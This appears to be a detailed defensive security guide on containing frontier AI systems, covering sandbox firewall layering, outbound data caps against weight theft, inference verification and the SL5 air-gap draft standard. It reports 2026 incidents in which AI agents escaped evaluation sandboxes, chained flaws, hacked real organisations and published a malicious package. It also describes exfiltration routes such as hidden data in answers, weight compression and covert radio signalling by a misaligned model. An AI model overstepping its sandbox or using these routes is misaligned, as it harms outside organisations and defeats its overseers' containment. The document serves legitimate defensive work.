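| A host server, including its rules | Cluster firewall | Passes, but other sandboxes on the server are exposed |
| The package store | Cluster firewall | Passes, but the store can send bad packages to every sandbox |
| The cluster firewall | Host rules | Passes |
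| A package store that someone has given internet access | Nothing | Fails |
| An account that can change both sets of rules | Nothing | Fails |

The package store with internet access resembles OpenAI's arrangement before July. An attacker who takes over that store doesn't have to break either layer around the sandbox, so the operator has to test every service along the chain.

The account in the last row is easy to overlook. Two firewalls count as one if the same administrator login or automated deployment system can change both. They also count as one if they run the same software, because a single flaw could open both. The firewalls need different administrators and should preferably be different products.

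An attacker who finds several flaws can still breach a network that passes the test. In the table's design, an agent could get out by escaping to the host server and then breaking the cluster firewall. OpenAI's agents combined flaws in this way when they moved from Artifactory to the cluster on 19 July. The requirement is therefore a minimum, and sandboxes for the most capable models should withstand two compromises. Removing connections is the simplest way to achieve this, since a sandbox with no package store has one fewer service to defend.

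### Open connections at Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, so the models didn't need to exploit a flaw to get out. They attacked the organisations with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords.

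The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. In one incident, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first review had missed. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

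In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, but the later assessment concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed considerable evidence that the systems were real. A model's belief that it is in a simulation therefore cannot replace a closed network.

Other companies' models had the same kind of access at Irregular. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models at Irregular had broken into a real website because it had the same name as the fictional target. Meta confirmed a similar incident to Fortune (2026) that week. In a letter to Meta, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned the company's sandboxing and its detection of unusual behaviour. Irregular told Reuters, in a report carried by Shepparton News, that the cause was the same environment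 problem Anthropic had disclosed and that no sandbox escape was involved.

No deny-by-default rule was in force during the Irregular incidents, so they are not evidence that such rules fail. They show how easily an operator can believe that a network is closed when it is open. Anthropic already blocked outbound traffic by default on its own computing clusters, but that setting could not protect an environment run by another company.

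The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In an evaluation that began on 25 July, it identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had named the systems that the agents could attack but had not told them how they could use the internet. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. This limited the damage, but agents had already acted on real outside services. A per-task allowlist or a recorded set of tools would have left them fewer ways to do so.

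Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Its new default for cyber evaluations is a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model's API, with the API keys kept outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation. A simple attempt to connect to an outside address would probably have revealed the open connections at Irregular before any model used them.

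## Limit how much can leave

Every allowlist leaves some paths open, and an attacker who takes over one can use it to send data out. Limiting outbound volume restricts how much they can send. This does little to protect a password or a page of research notes, which fit through almost any connection, but a leading model's weights are far larger than the answers people want from it. A thousand words of English take up about six kilobytes, so one terabyte of weights is the size of about 170 million answers of that length. A limit can therefore leave enough bandwidth for normal use while making the weights take far too long to steal.

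### Anthropic's limits and the SL5 draft

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The limits were among more than 100 new controls, and the company considered them unusually experimental.

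Anthropic called the limits preliminary. It planned to lower them until even a thief who had taken over much of the company's systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed. The work had already improved staff's ability to detect and respond to attacks, because they had to learn how data was leaving the internal systems before they could limit it. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation for a possible move to air-gapped networks.

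In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the controls make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect, which falls short of the goal it set in 2025. Neither the report nor the 2025 document gives the actual limit. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), bandwidth limits were still among ten listed controls that summer. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have a known weakness. The company designed these protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies, and it doesn't claim they would stop a state's best attackers.

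Thiergart and colleagues ask for a stricter version in the SL5 draft standard, building on NIST's control SC-7(10), which requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and test whether it can. NIST suggests techniques such as watching for unexpected volumes of traffic, but not a fixed cap. The SL5 draft adds a cap for weight enclaves and requires hardware to enforce it, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. An attacker with administrator rights can turn off a software limit, as with a host firewall, but can't make a one-megabit link carry ten megabits.

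The draft doesn't specify a cap, so each organisation has to choose one that makes theft impractically slow, given the size of its model and the attackers it expects. This approach assumes, as Thiergart and colleagues state, that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If that isn't true for an organisation, it needs other controls.

### How long a theft takes

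The shortest possible transfer time is the size of the weights divided by the available rate. A thief who compresses the weights first has less to send:

```
time = size of the weights / (compression factor × available rate)
```

The table applies this to an illustrative one-terabyte model (eight trillion bits). The last column uses the sixteenfold compression reported in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

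| Rate available to the thief | Uncompressed | Compressed sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days |

At 100 gigabits per second, a thief can finish copying the weights out before anyone can respond. A cap of one megabit per second gives staff three months to notice the theft, or less than a week if the thief compresses the weights. To give staff three months even with compression, the operator would have to lower the cap to about 62 kilobits per second.

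Suppose staff have a 1% chance of detecting the theft on any given day. The thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is then 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each day of the transfer. That comes to about 39% over 93 days and 94% over 5.8 days. The result depends heavily on how good the detection is:

| Daily chance of detection | Thief escapes notice for 93 days | Thief escapes notice for 5.8 days |
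|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 94% |
| 10% | Less than 0.01% | 54% |

If detection is very poor, even a theft that takes three months will probably succeed. A low cap on the outbound data rate is therefore a poor substitute for monitoring, though it makes good monitoring much more effective.

The calculation assumes that the daily chance of detection stays the same however much the thief sends. Brown and colleagues make the same assumption in their model and list it as a limitation. A thief who fills the whole link is easier to notice than one who uses a small part of it, so a careful thief would send data more slowly than the cap allows. But a very slow theft may not be worth finishing, because the model may have lost its value by the time the last piece arrives (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*).

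### How far a thief can compress the weights

Companies compress models, usually by a factor of two to four, to make them cheaper to run. They can't go much further because the compressed model has to work well immediately. A thief can compress the weights more, accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later with more training. Brown and colleagues measured how much smaller the weights can get this way. They tested two open models, which normally use 16 bits per weight, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

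| Model and retraining | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| Retrained on 1 billion tokens | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5 |
| Retrained on 1 billion tokens | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9 |
| Retrained on 1 billion tokens | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| Retrained on 50 million tokens | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5 |
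| Retrained on 50 million tokens | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2 |
| Retrained on 50 million tokens | 1.5 | 10.7-fold | 48.5 |

The main result is that the smaller model, compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, lost only 1.6 points. Brown and colleagues call this sixteenfold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is 13.9. The correction matters little to a defender, since it lengthens the theft in the earlier example only from 5.8 days to 6.7. The test score also doesn't capture some of the damage. The model's log loss, its average error in predicting web text, rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it had become noticeably worse at its basic task.

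Retraining used one billion tokens, about 0.014% of the seven trillion originally used to train Qwen2. If the same proportion held for a model that cost $100 million to train, the repair would cost about $14,000. Random weights that went through the same process scored 25.6, no better than guessing, so the repaired model's performance did not come from the retraining alone.

The evidence gets weaker as the models get larger. Qwen2-7B lost 22 points at 1.5 bits per weight, but it also received only a twentieth of the retraining data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of less retraining. At the two milder settings, an existing compression method did about as well as the new one. For Llama-3-70B, the largest model, Brown and colleagues measured only how far the compressed weights differed from the originals. The difference stayed small down to 0.1 bits per weight,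 a 160-fold reduction, but they lacked the resources for full evaluations. So nobody has shown that a large model compressed this far would be useful after repair. The paper's claim of up to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" goes beyond its accuracy tests, the most extreme of which was a 28-fold reduction that lowered accuracy by eight points.

A sixteenfold reduction from 16-bit weights is a reasonable planning assumption, and an operator with very valuable weights could also check what happens at 100-fold. It helps to count weights instead of file sizes, because many companies already store the copy they serve at eight or four bits per weight. At 1.15 bits each, a trillion weights take up 144 gigabytes regardless of how the operator stored them, so an eight-bit file would shrink only sevenfold.

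Making weights harder to compress hasn't helped much so far. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, but this made it only 3–10% harder to compress. They also examined a proposal to keep altering the weights, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. They found a way to undo this for a single layer, although recovering a whole model proved much harder.

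Their most promising defence was a watermark that records when and where a copy of the weights was in use. It survived ordinary further training, but they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark could help investigators find out which site lost the weights, but it doesn't slow a theft.

### When the answers add up to a terabyte

A popular service can send out more data than its own weights contain. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the service produces one million tokens per second at four bytes each. At four megabytes per second, it sends a terabyte in 2.9 days. If an attacker compressed the weights sixteenfold, the stolen copy would be only as large as 4.3 hours of the service's output. The operator can't cap total output below four megabytes per second without turning customers away, so a total cap alone can't protect the model.

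An internal service with a thousandth of that traffic takes about eight years to send a terabyte. Compression reduces this to six months, which still gives staff a fair chance of noticing. The SL5 draft describes a network that serves only internal users, so a cap suits it much better than it suits a public service.

A thief who has taken over a public inference server can't replace every answer with stolen data, because customers would complain. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who instead hides data in ordinary-looking answers and collects it through accounts on the service. They estimate the number of days this takes as

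```
T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)
```

Here M is the size of the model, E is the data each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The compression term, c, must be the fraction of the model's size that remains after compression. The paper defines it as the reduction in size and elsewhere refers to "16×" compression, but putting 16 into this formula would make a compressed theft take longer. The paper's list of estimates does use a fraction, 1/32.

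That list describes a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes. The thief controls up to 200,000 accounts and can use up to a tenth of each answer. Putting these upper limits into the formula gives the following times:

| What each account receives per day | Data per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kB | 16 years | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
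| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

These are close to worst cases, since few thieves could run 200,000 accounts unnoticed and 32-fold compression would probably damage the model. But the differences between the rows don't depend on those assumptions. Adding images and half an hour of speech multiplies the outgoing data about a thousandfold, which has a far larger effect than any compression Brown and colleagues tested.

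The operator can avoid most of this increase by putting the speech, image and video generators in a different segment from the language model. Only text then has to leave the segment that holds the language model's weights, so that segment's cap can stay low. The generators' segment still needs a higher cap, which makes their weights easier to steal, but those weights are usually less valuable.

### Check that the answers are genuine

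The operator of a busy service can also check that its servers send out only what the model should have produced, which researchers call inference verification. Simple filters look for strange text, such as long strings of numbers, but a skilled thief can make hidden data look like normal writing. Rinberg and colleagues use a stricter test, which works because a model's weights, the prompt and a random seed (the number that sets the model's random choices) together almost completely determine the answer. Small differences in how chips round their arithmetic can still change some tokens. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently with the same seed, and a thief has to hide the data within that variation or risk detection.

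In this design, the gateway logs every prompt and answer along with the seed and model version. An isolated verification server picks some answers at random and runs them through a trusted copy of the model. For each token, the server estimates how likely the model was to choose that token with the recorded seed. It flags tokens that are too unlikely, and staff investigate large discrepancies.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chats and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, a thief trying to avoid being flagged could use less than 0.5% of the information the answers could otherwise carry, which slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit on what could leak, and they expect a real thief to achieve much less.

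For the service that sends a terabyte in 2.9 days, a 200-fold slowdown stretches the time to about 19 months. Compressing the data sixteenfold cuts that to 36 days. The slowdown is 200-fold for a thief who could otherwise use the whole of every answer, but closer to 20-fold for the careful thief that Brown and colleagues describe, who can use only a tenth.

Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because a model can process the finished text all at once rather than token by token. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this makes three to five times better use of the hardware when texts are short. The operator also needs to check only a sample. If the illustrative service sends 173 million answers a day, each about two kilobytes, and 1% of them carry stolen data, checking one answer in a thousand would cover about 1,700 of the bad ones each day and add at most about 0.1% to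 the service's computing costs. Paying staff to investigate flagged answers would probably cost more.

The amount of that work depends on the false-positive rate, which the paper reports inconsistently. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The example's daily sample contains 86 million tokens. If the rate applies to each token, the verification server would wrongly flag about 860,000 tokens a day at 1%, or 8,600 at 0.01%. An operator should measure the rate on its own traffic before relying on the method.

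The design protects against a thief who completely controls the inference server, but only if the verification server and the log are secure and every outgoing message matches a recorded request. The thief must also be unable to predict which answers the verification server will check, or to send signals through a side channel such as the time between answers. The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, so it belongs in a protected segment with no route to the outside. The experiments didn't cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference, and supporting it would require extending the method.

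Anthropic has started to try verification in practice, initially for a different purpose, which was to detect attackers who modify a model after training (*Previous goals*, 2026). In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that a prototype was running on production inference to check that outputs came from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare, harmless fault.

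Anthropic gave no figures for detection or cost. A check for altered weights may also miss hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues explain that some methods confirm only that a text is consistent with a model's calculations, so a thief could write the text first and produce matching evidence afterwards.

### Caps for machines, users and sites

An operator can cap outbound data per machine, per user or for a whole site. Each cap fails if a thief can spread the theft across many machines, users or sites.

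| Cap on each | What it is good for | Where it fails | Illustrative theft of one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Finding a server that sends more than its neighbours | The thief controls many machines | 10,000 machines at 1 megabit per second take 13 minutes |
| User | Limiting what one account can collect | The thief has many accounts, or sends data somewhere other than to a user | 200,000 accounts at 1 megabyte a day take 5 days |
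| Site | Limiting the total, however the thief divides it | Several sites hold the same model | Ten sites at 1 megabit per second take 9 days |

Only a cap on total outbound data gives a reliable minimum time for stealing the weights. It works best at the boundary of the segment that holds the weights, because a cap on the whole building must also leave room for unrelated traffic such as office use and public downloads. If several sites hold the same model, the operator should divide one allowance among them. Caps on individual machines and users are still useful within the total, because they help staff trace unusual traffic to its source and stop one faulty program from using up everyone's allowance.

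The total has to cover every path out of the segment, including replies to users' requests, logs, backups and the management network.

If the log forwarder in the earlier example allowlist sends 50 gigabytes a day, a thief could use that one exception to steal the one-terabyte model in 30 hours by filling the logs with compressed weights. The operator could keep the full logs inside the network and forward only 50 megabytes of security events a day.

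### How to set the number

An operator can set the cap on outgoing data by dividing the size of the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief by the minimum time the theft should take. For the one-terabyte model and sixteenfold compression, that copy is 62.5 gigabytes. If staff have a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day and the operator wants the thief to have at most a 10% chance of escaping notice, the theft has to last about 229 days. The cap is then 273 megabytes a day, or about 25 kilobits per second.

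The internal service described earlier sends 346 megabytes a day, which would exceed the limit. The operator could accept a higher risk, improve detection or reduce how much data has to leave. Raising the daily chance of detection to 5% would shorten the required time to 45 days and allow 1.4 gigabytes a day.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce outbound traffic. An operator can remove the model's private reasoning from its answers. If reasoning made up 60% of the internal service's tokens, this would cut the traffic to 138 megabytes a day. The operator can also send out summaries instead of full results, or move systems that need large amounts of output inside the weight enclave. Finally, the most capable model can send out just a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside then carry out.

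The cap also has to allow for uneven traffic. On a link fixed at 25 kilobits per second, a ten-kilobyte answer takes more than three seconds. A one-megabit-per-second link with the same total daily allowance would deliver it sooner, but a faulty or hostile program could use up that allowance in 36 minutes and stop everyone's work. An operator can combine a moderately fast link with a daily allowance, give each program its own share, and have the system alert staff well before the allowance runs out.

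A cap that makes weight theft slow may do almost nothing against distillation, which needs far less data. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic treats about 10,000 transcripts as the volume needed for a successful distillation attack. If each transcript were 20 kilobytes, the total would be 200 megabytes, less than the 273 megabytes the cap allows per day.

Legitimate bulk transfers need a separate route. Copying the one-terabyte model to another site at 25 kilobits per second would take ten years, so engineers will ask for exceptions. If an administrator can raise the cap from a laptop, a thief with that administrator's password can raise it too. Thiergart and colleagues require transfers above the cap to travel on encrypted physical media, which leaves the limit on the link unchanged. Exceptions are a practical problem for companies that already have such limits. In 2025, Anthropic said it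 still had to reduce the number of exceptions to its security controls and ways of bypassing them.

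## Disconnect the most sensitive systems

Even a strict volume limit leaves a connection in place, and the devices that guard it can contain undiscovered flaws. An air gap means that a protected network has no connection to outside networks, so an attacker on the internet who knows of an unpatched flaw in the operator's firewall has no network path for exploiting it.

An allowlist isn't enough if the operator expects attackers who can find several unknown flaws and combine them. OpenAI's agents did this to a package manager and the cluster behind it in July 2026, and a leading intelligence service has far more people and time. Disconnecting a system is practical only if it can work without a live connection. A research cluster can, because it can receive its data in batches, but a public chatbot has to stay connected to its users.

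An air gap also makes some mistakes harder. One wrong setting can open a firewall without anyone noticing, whereas joining two disconnected networks takes a cable, a radio or a disk. But researchers still need to bring in data and software and get results out. The operator has to replace permanent connections with individual transfers, and the network's security depends on how well those transfers work.

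### The attackers and the assets

The SL5 draft standard is a detailed public design for a disconnected AI network, proposed as a voluntary standard. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a project within the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, AI companies will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

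The draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They can spend years on it, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The draft is intended mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that, at that stage, a leading model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the revenue it earns from customers.

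The case for disconnecting depends heavily on the premise that the company's best model does most of its useful work internally. If it does, the company loses relatively little by taking it off the internet. The case is much weaker for a company that depends on revenue from selling access to its best model.

The assets to protect include the weights of "covered models", the models that the company decides need SL5 protection. They also include research and software that would help a rival build something similar, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that a rival could use for distillation. This version contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models.

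### A research network with enclaves inside it

The outer layer of the design is the SL5 Network, where the company develops, trains and internally uses its models. It has no connection to outside networks. It can include several data centres and offices in different cities if each meets the same physical standard. Every machine with a network path to protected information must be in a "Red Zone", a room built to rules adapted from those for US intelligence facilities.

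Within this network are the weight enclaves, which hold the covered models.

| Part | What it is for | What code can run | What it connects to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging area | Receiving and screening outside data | Screening software | Physically separate from internal systems |
| SL5 Network outside the enclaves | Research, lower-risk models and experiments run by models | Approved software, plus unreviewed code in confined machines | The company's other SL5 sites and the enclaves |
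| Weight enclave | Training, inference, fine-tuning and study of covered models | Tested and signed code only | The surrounding SL5 Network, with a hardware limit on outbound data |

Thiergart and colleagues also call the enclaves air-gapped, which is misleading because an enclave receives code and requests from the surrounding network and sends back answers. Its boundary is very strict, but the only actual air gap is the one around the whole SL5 Network.

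The two layers let two kinds of work follow different rules. A covered model can write an experiment and have it run in a confined physical or virtual machine outside the enclave, without a full human review of the code. Even if the code is hostile, it has no direct access to the weights and no internet connection.

Some research doesn't fit this arrangement. An experiment that changes a covered model needs its weights, so it has to run inside an enclave as signed code. Researchers could develop the method outside on a less sensitive model and bring it in when it's finished, but methods that work on a small model sometimes fail on a larger one.

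Even with its network cables removed, electronic equipment gives off radio waves that can reveal what it is processing, and Thiergart and colleagues note that an advanced model might deliberately vary them to communicate. They therefore ban wireless devices from Red Zones and require shielded racks for enclave systems that process covered models. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of the original power.

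### Data coming in

Suppose the company licenses ten million documents for training. They arrive in the staging area, where software screens them. Thiergart and colleagues require this screening for text, images, audio, video and code, whatever their intended use. Documents that pass can move to the internal network, and the rest go into quarantine.

People then review the quarantined documents, or a sample large enough to check that the software works. If the software flags one document in a thousand, the shipment produces 10,000 documents to review, which takes 333 hours at two minutes each. A company that reviews only a sample should leave the other documents in quarantine, since nobody has cleared them.

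The company also records which version of the screening software checked each item. When a much better version appears, staff can rescan the old data and may find bad items that the company is already using.

### Code entering an enclave

An engineer who wants to change the inference software writes and tests the new version outside the enclave. An authorised person or system signs it after the required evaluation, and the enclave's accelerators check the signature before running it. The check covers the small programs that carry out individual operations as well as the main application. A hostile server therefore can't simply send the accelerator a new instruction to copy its memory.

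The draft prohibits interactive coding inside the enclave that holds the weights, so an engineer can't open a command line there to try a fix. If a bug appears only with the full model, each attempted fix may need another round of testing and signing.

An attacker who controls the server might leak data using only signed code, by running several approved operations in an order that nobody intended. Thiergart and colleagues discuss two defences but list the feasibility of both as an open question. The accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations, or engineers could combine many small operations into a few larger ones and check that those don't leak.

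Current chips also fall short of the design. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected environment in the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, whereas SL5 requires the accelerator to enforce these itself. Chipmakers have to design these features in before production, so a company can't add them after buying the hardware.

### Results leaving

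A covered model can send only the plan for an experiment out of the enclave. A less capable model outside then runs the experiment, and a summary of the results goes back in. A two-page plan takes up a few kilobytes, while the experiment may produce terabytes of data that never have to cross the enclave's boundary.

Through this exchange, the covered model can influence code outside the enclave, and that code can send text back. A misaligned model could try to pass instructions to its own experiments. The volume limit doesn't prevent this, because a harmful instruction can fit in one sentence.

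At this point the result is still inside the air gap. Publishing a paper or releasing a model requires a second transfer, from the SL5 Network to the outside world. Version 0.1 has detailed rules for incoming data but no specific procedure for this transfer, so an operator has to design one.

### One-way links and inspected transfer stations

A one-way link, often called a data diode, is typically an optical connection with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. It has no return path, so an attacker can't reverse the link by changing a software setting. Ordinary network protocols require replies, so a server on each side has to imitate them. The receiver can't request a damaged file again, so the sender adds error-correcting data or sends everything more than once.

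An inspected transfer station is a computer that receives a file from one network, checks it and passes it to another. A strict station accepts only a few simple formats and copies the needed content into a new file, leaving out hidden programs and unexpected attachments. People can review the files that software can't judge.

| Method | What it stops | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| One-way link into the protected network | Data leaving over that link | Malware, poisoned data and planted instructions |
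| One-way link out of the protected network | Attacks arriving over that link | Anything the sender transmits, including stolen weights |
| Inspected transfer station | Forbidden formats, known malware and content removed in rebuilding the file | New malware, misleading text and data hidden in permitted content |

An inward link suits the path from the staging area to the research network. Malware that arrives this way can't send anything back over the link, although it could still sabotage a training run. Thiergart and colleagues don't require one-way hardware here. They let the organisation choose the mechanism, provided that nothing can bypass the screening.

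A transfer station is better for outgoing results, because somebody has to decide whether each file should leave. The station can also reduce the space for hidden data, for example by rounding numbers. A table of 10,000 measurements takes up 80 kilobytes when stored as 64-bit numbers, but can carry only about 12 kilobytes of information when rounded to three digits. Readers rarely need more precision.

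Two one-way links in opposite directions can form a two-way connection. If the servers at the ends forward data automatically, an attacker can send commands over one link and receive answers over the other. A transfer station in at least one direction makes this harder. The station has to open files that may be malicious, so its software should be small and accept few file formats. According to NIST guidance reproduced in the draft, high-assurance products of this kind are generally not available off the shelf.

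### Links between sites

A company with two SL5 data centres and an office in San Francisco needs to connect them over cables between cities, which run through places it doesn't control. An inline network encryptor encrypts everything leaving a site and decrypts what arrives. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two in series, from different suppliers, for each connection between sites. If an attacker knows a flaw in one product, the other should still keep the data unreadable.

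The benefit depends on how different the two products are. The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers, but two manufacturers may use the same chip or the same open-source encryption library, so a buyer should ask whether the products share either. Encryption leaves the timing and volume of traffic visible, so a hostile insider could vary them to signal to someone watching the cable.

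Both encryptors should fail closed, which means that traffic stops when either device breaks. This makes the link less reliable. If each device is available 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, the expected downtime is:

```
one encryptor:             (1 − 0.999)  × 8,760 hours =  8.8 hours a year
two in series:             (1 − 0.999²) × 8,760 hours = 17.5 hours a year
two at each end of a link: (1 − 0.999⁴) × 8,760 hours = 35.0 hours a year
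```

The second encryptor raises downtime at one end from about 8.8 to 17.5 hours a year. The link needs a matching pair at the other end, which brings the total to 35 hours. With a separate backup link that has its own four encryptors, both links would be down at once for about eight minutes a year, assuming they fail independently, but there would be twice as many devices to protect. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to provide this redundancy. Whatever the arrangement, staff must not be able to bypass a broken encryptor with a spare cable.

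The rules for weight enclaves are stricter. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network link may directly connect two enclaves. Even encrypted enclave traffic must travel through a protected distribution system, such as a hardened and alarmed conduit, when it leaves a Red Zone. Such a conduit is practical between neighbouring buildings but not across a country, so the draft should clarify whether the rule also covers a model's answers to researchers in another city.

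### A courier instead of a cable

Transfers above an enclave's volume limit have to go on encrypted physical media. A courier can carry a surprising amount. If 100 terabytes take 12 hours to arrive, the average rate is:

```
100 terabytes = 800 trillion bits
800 trillion bits / 43,200 seconds = 18.5 gigabits per second
```

If the journey takes 12 hours and each site can read or write ten gigabytes per second, loading and unloading add 5.6 hours. This lowers the average transfer rate to about 12.7 gigabits per second, which is still enough for moving datasets, backups and finished models.

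Distributed training has a different problem, because machines that train one model together normally exchange results at every step. If each exchange had to wait for a 12-hour courier delivery, a run of one million steps would spend about 1,370 years waiting. Larger disks wouldn't help, since the delay is the same for one gigabyte as for 100 terabytes.

Sites could train separately for a day and then combine their results. At ten seconds per step, each would complete 8,640 steps between exchanges, and the copies of the model could drift far apart. Reinforcement learning may tolerate this better, because much of the work is generating attempts, which each site can do on its own. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest a daily exchange of this kind, but acknowledge that training across sites may prove infeasible under their rules.

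One of the draft's three main open questions is whether long-distance links can withstand a state's best attackers, even with several encryptors in series. If they can't, the effects would go beyond training, because remote offices depend on the same links. The company would have to disconnect those offices or move its researchers to the data centre.

The courier route needs its own strong protection. A case that holds 100 terabytes can carry 100 copies of a one-terabyte model, so it could let out far more data than the capped link. The draft requires two authorised people for operations on covered models, at least one of whom must be a specially vetted custodian. The sending site should also encrypt each disk so that only the receiving enclave can open it, and the receiving site should check the disk for tampering before connecting it to anything important.

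### The case against disconnecting

**Cost and lost productivity.** Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions to build and considers construction unlikely without US government support. Nevo also argues that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it pays for strong security and its rivals don't. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, warned that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce productivity prohibitively, and that top engineers would not want to move to data centres in the desert. The draft addresses this by connecting remote offices over encrypted links, but it also expresses doubts about the security of those links.

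**Disconnection slows patching.** A connected cluster might install a supplier's urgent fix the day it is published. On a disconnected network, the fix has to pass through staging and testing first, and code for an enclave also needs a signature. Outside attackers can't easily reach the flaw in the meantime, but an intruder or a misaligned model already inside can. Running less software leaves less to patch. The draft limits enclaves to the minimum necessary, and Thiergart called for radically simpler systems in the 2025 talk.

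A company can keep an unreleased model disconnected, but it can't air-gap a copy that it sells access to over the internet. That copy has only the protection of a connected network. Haslam (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, reported in September that air-gapped servers had become vital to some big AI users. Installing a closed model on servers at a customer's site may make the customer's data safer, but it gives the developer another copy of the weights to protect.

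**Insiders.** People who work inside the air gap can still misuse their access, and bribery or blackmail becomes more attractive to an attacker who can't get in over the internet. The draft therefore combines background checks and monitoring with a rule that two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. It leaves open whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. A covered model is also inside the air gap. Thiergart doubted that anyone could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely and saw strong containment as a way to gain time.

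These objections are good reasons not to disconnect everything, but they are much weaker for archived checkpoints and code-signing keys, which rarely need a live connection. An operator can take those offline without redesigning its research network.

### What has happened since March 2026

The draft still appears to be at its first version. An online copy from the SL5 Task Force (2026) lists its latest update as 4 June but is still numbered 0.1. The task force has asked AI companies, governments and data centre operators for comments, but few detailed responses seem to be public.

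Thiergart presented the draft at a workshop in July, according to the programme from NIST (2026). RAND presented a standard for SL3 in the same session, and Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, presented a separate set of rules for secure AI buildings. Being on the programme does not mean that NIST endorses the draft. The Foundation for American Innovation had recommended writing AI security rules as additions to NIST's existing controls, which gives the draft's format some independent support, but that recommendation did not cover the draft's air gap or enclaves.

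The US government's AI Action Plan calls for standards for high-security data centres used by the military and intelligence agencies. IST welcomed this but argued that private AI companies need the same protection.

No AI developer appears to have announced that it will follow the draft. Its acknowledgements include security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that this doesn't imply they endorse all of it. Anthropic has come closest to trying the idea. In February 2026 it proposed a very small mock research environment with isolated networks and "green lines" for limited remote connections. By May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

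The company continued with the project anyway. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to test how much this would reduce productivity. It had also examined which systems would take longest to adapt for air-gapped operation, and had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production. It had not focused on corresponding physical security, and it published no productivity figures.

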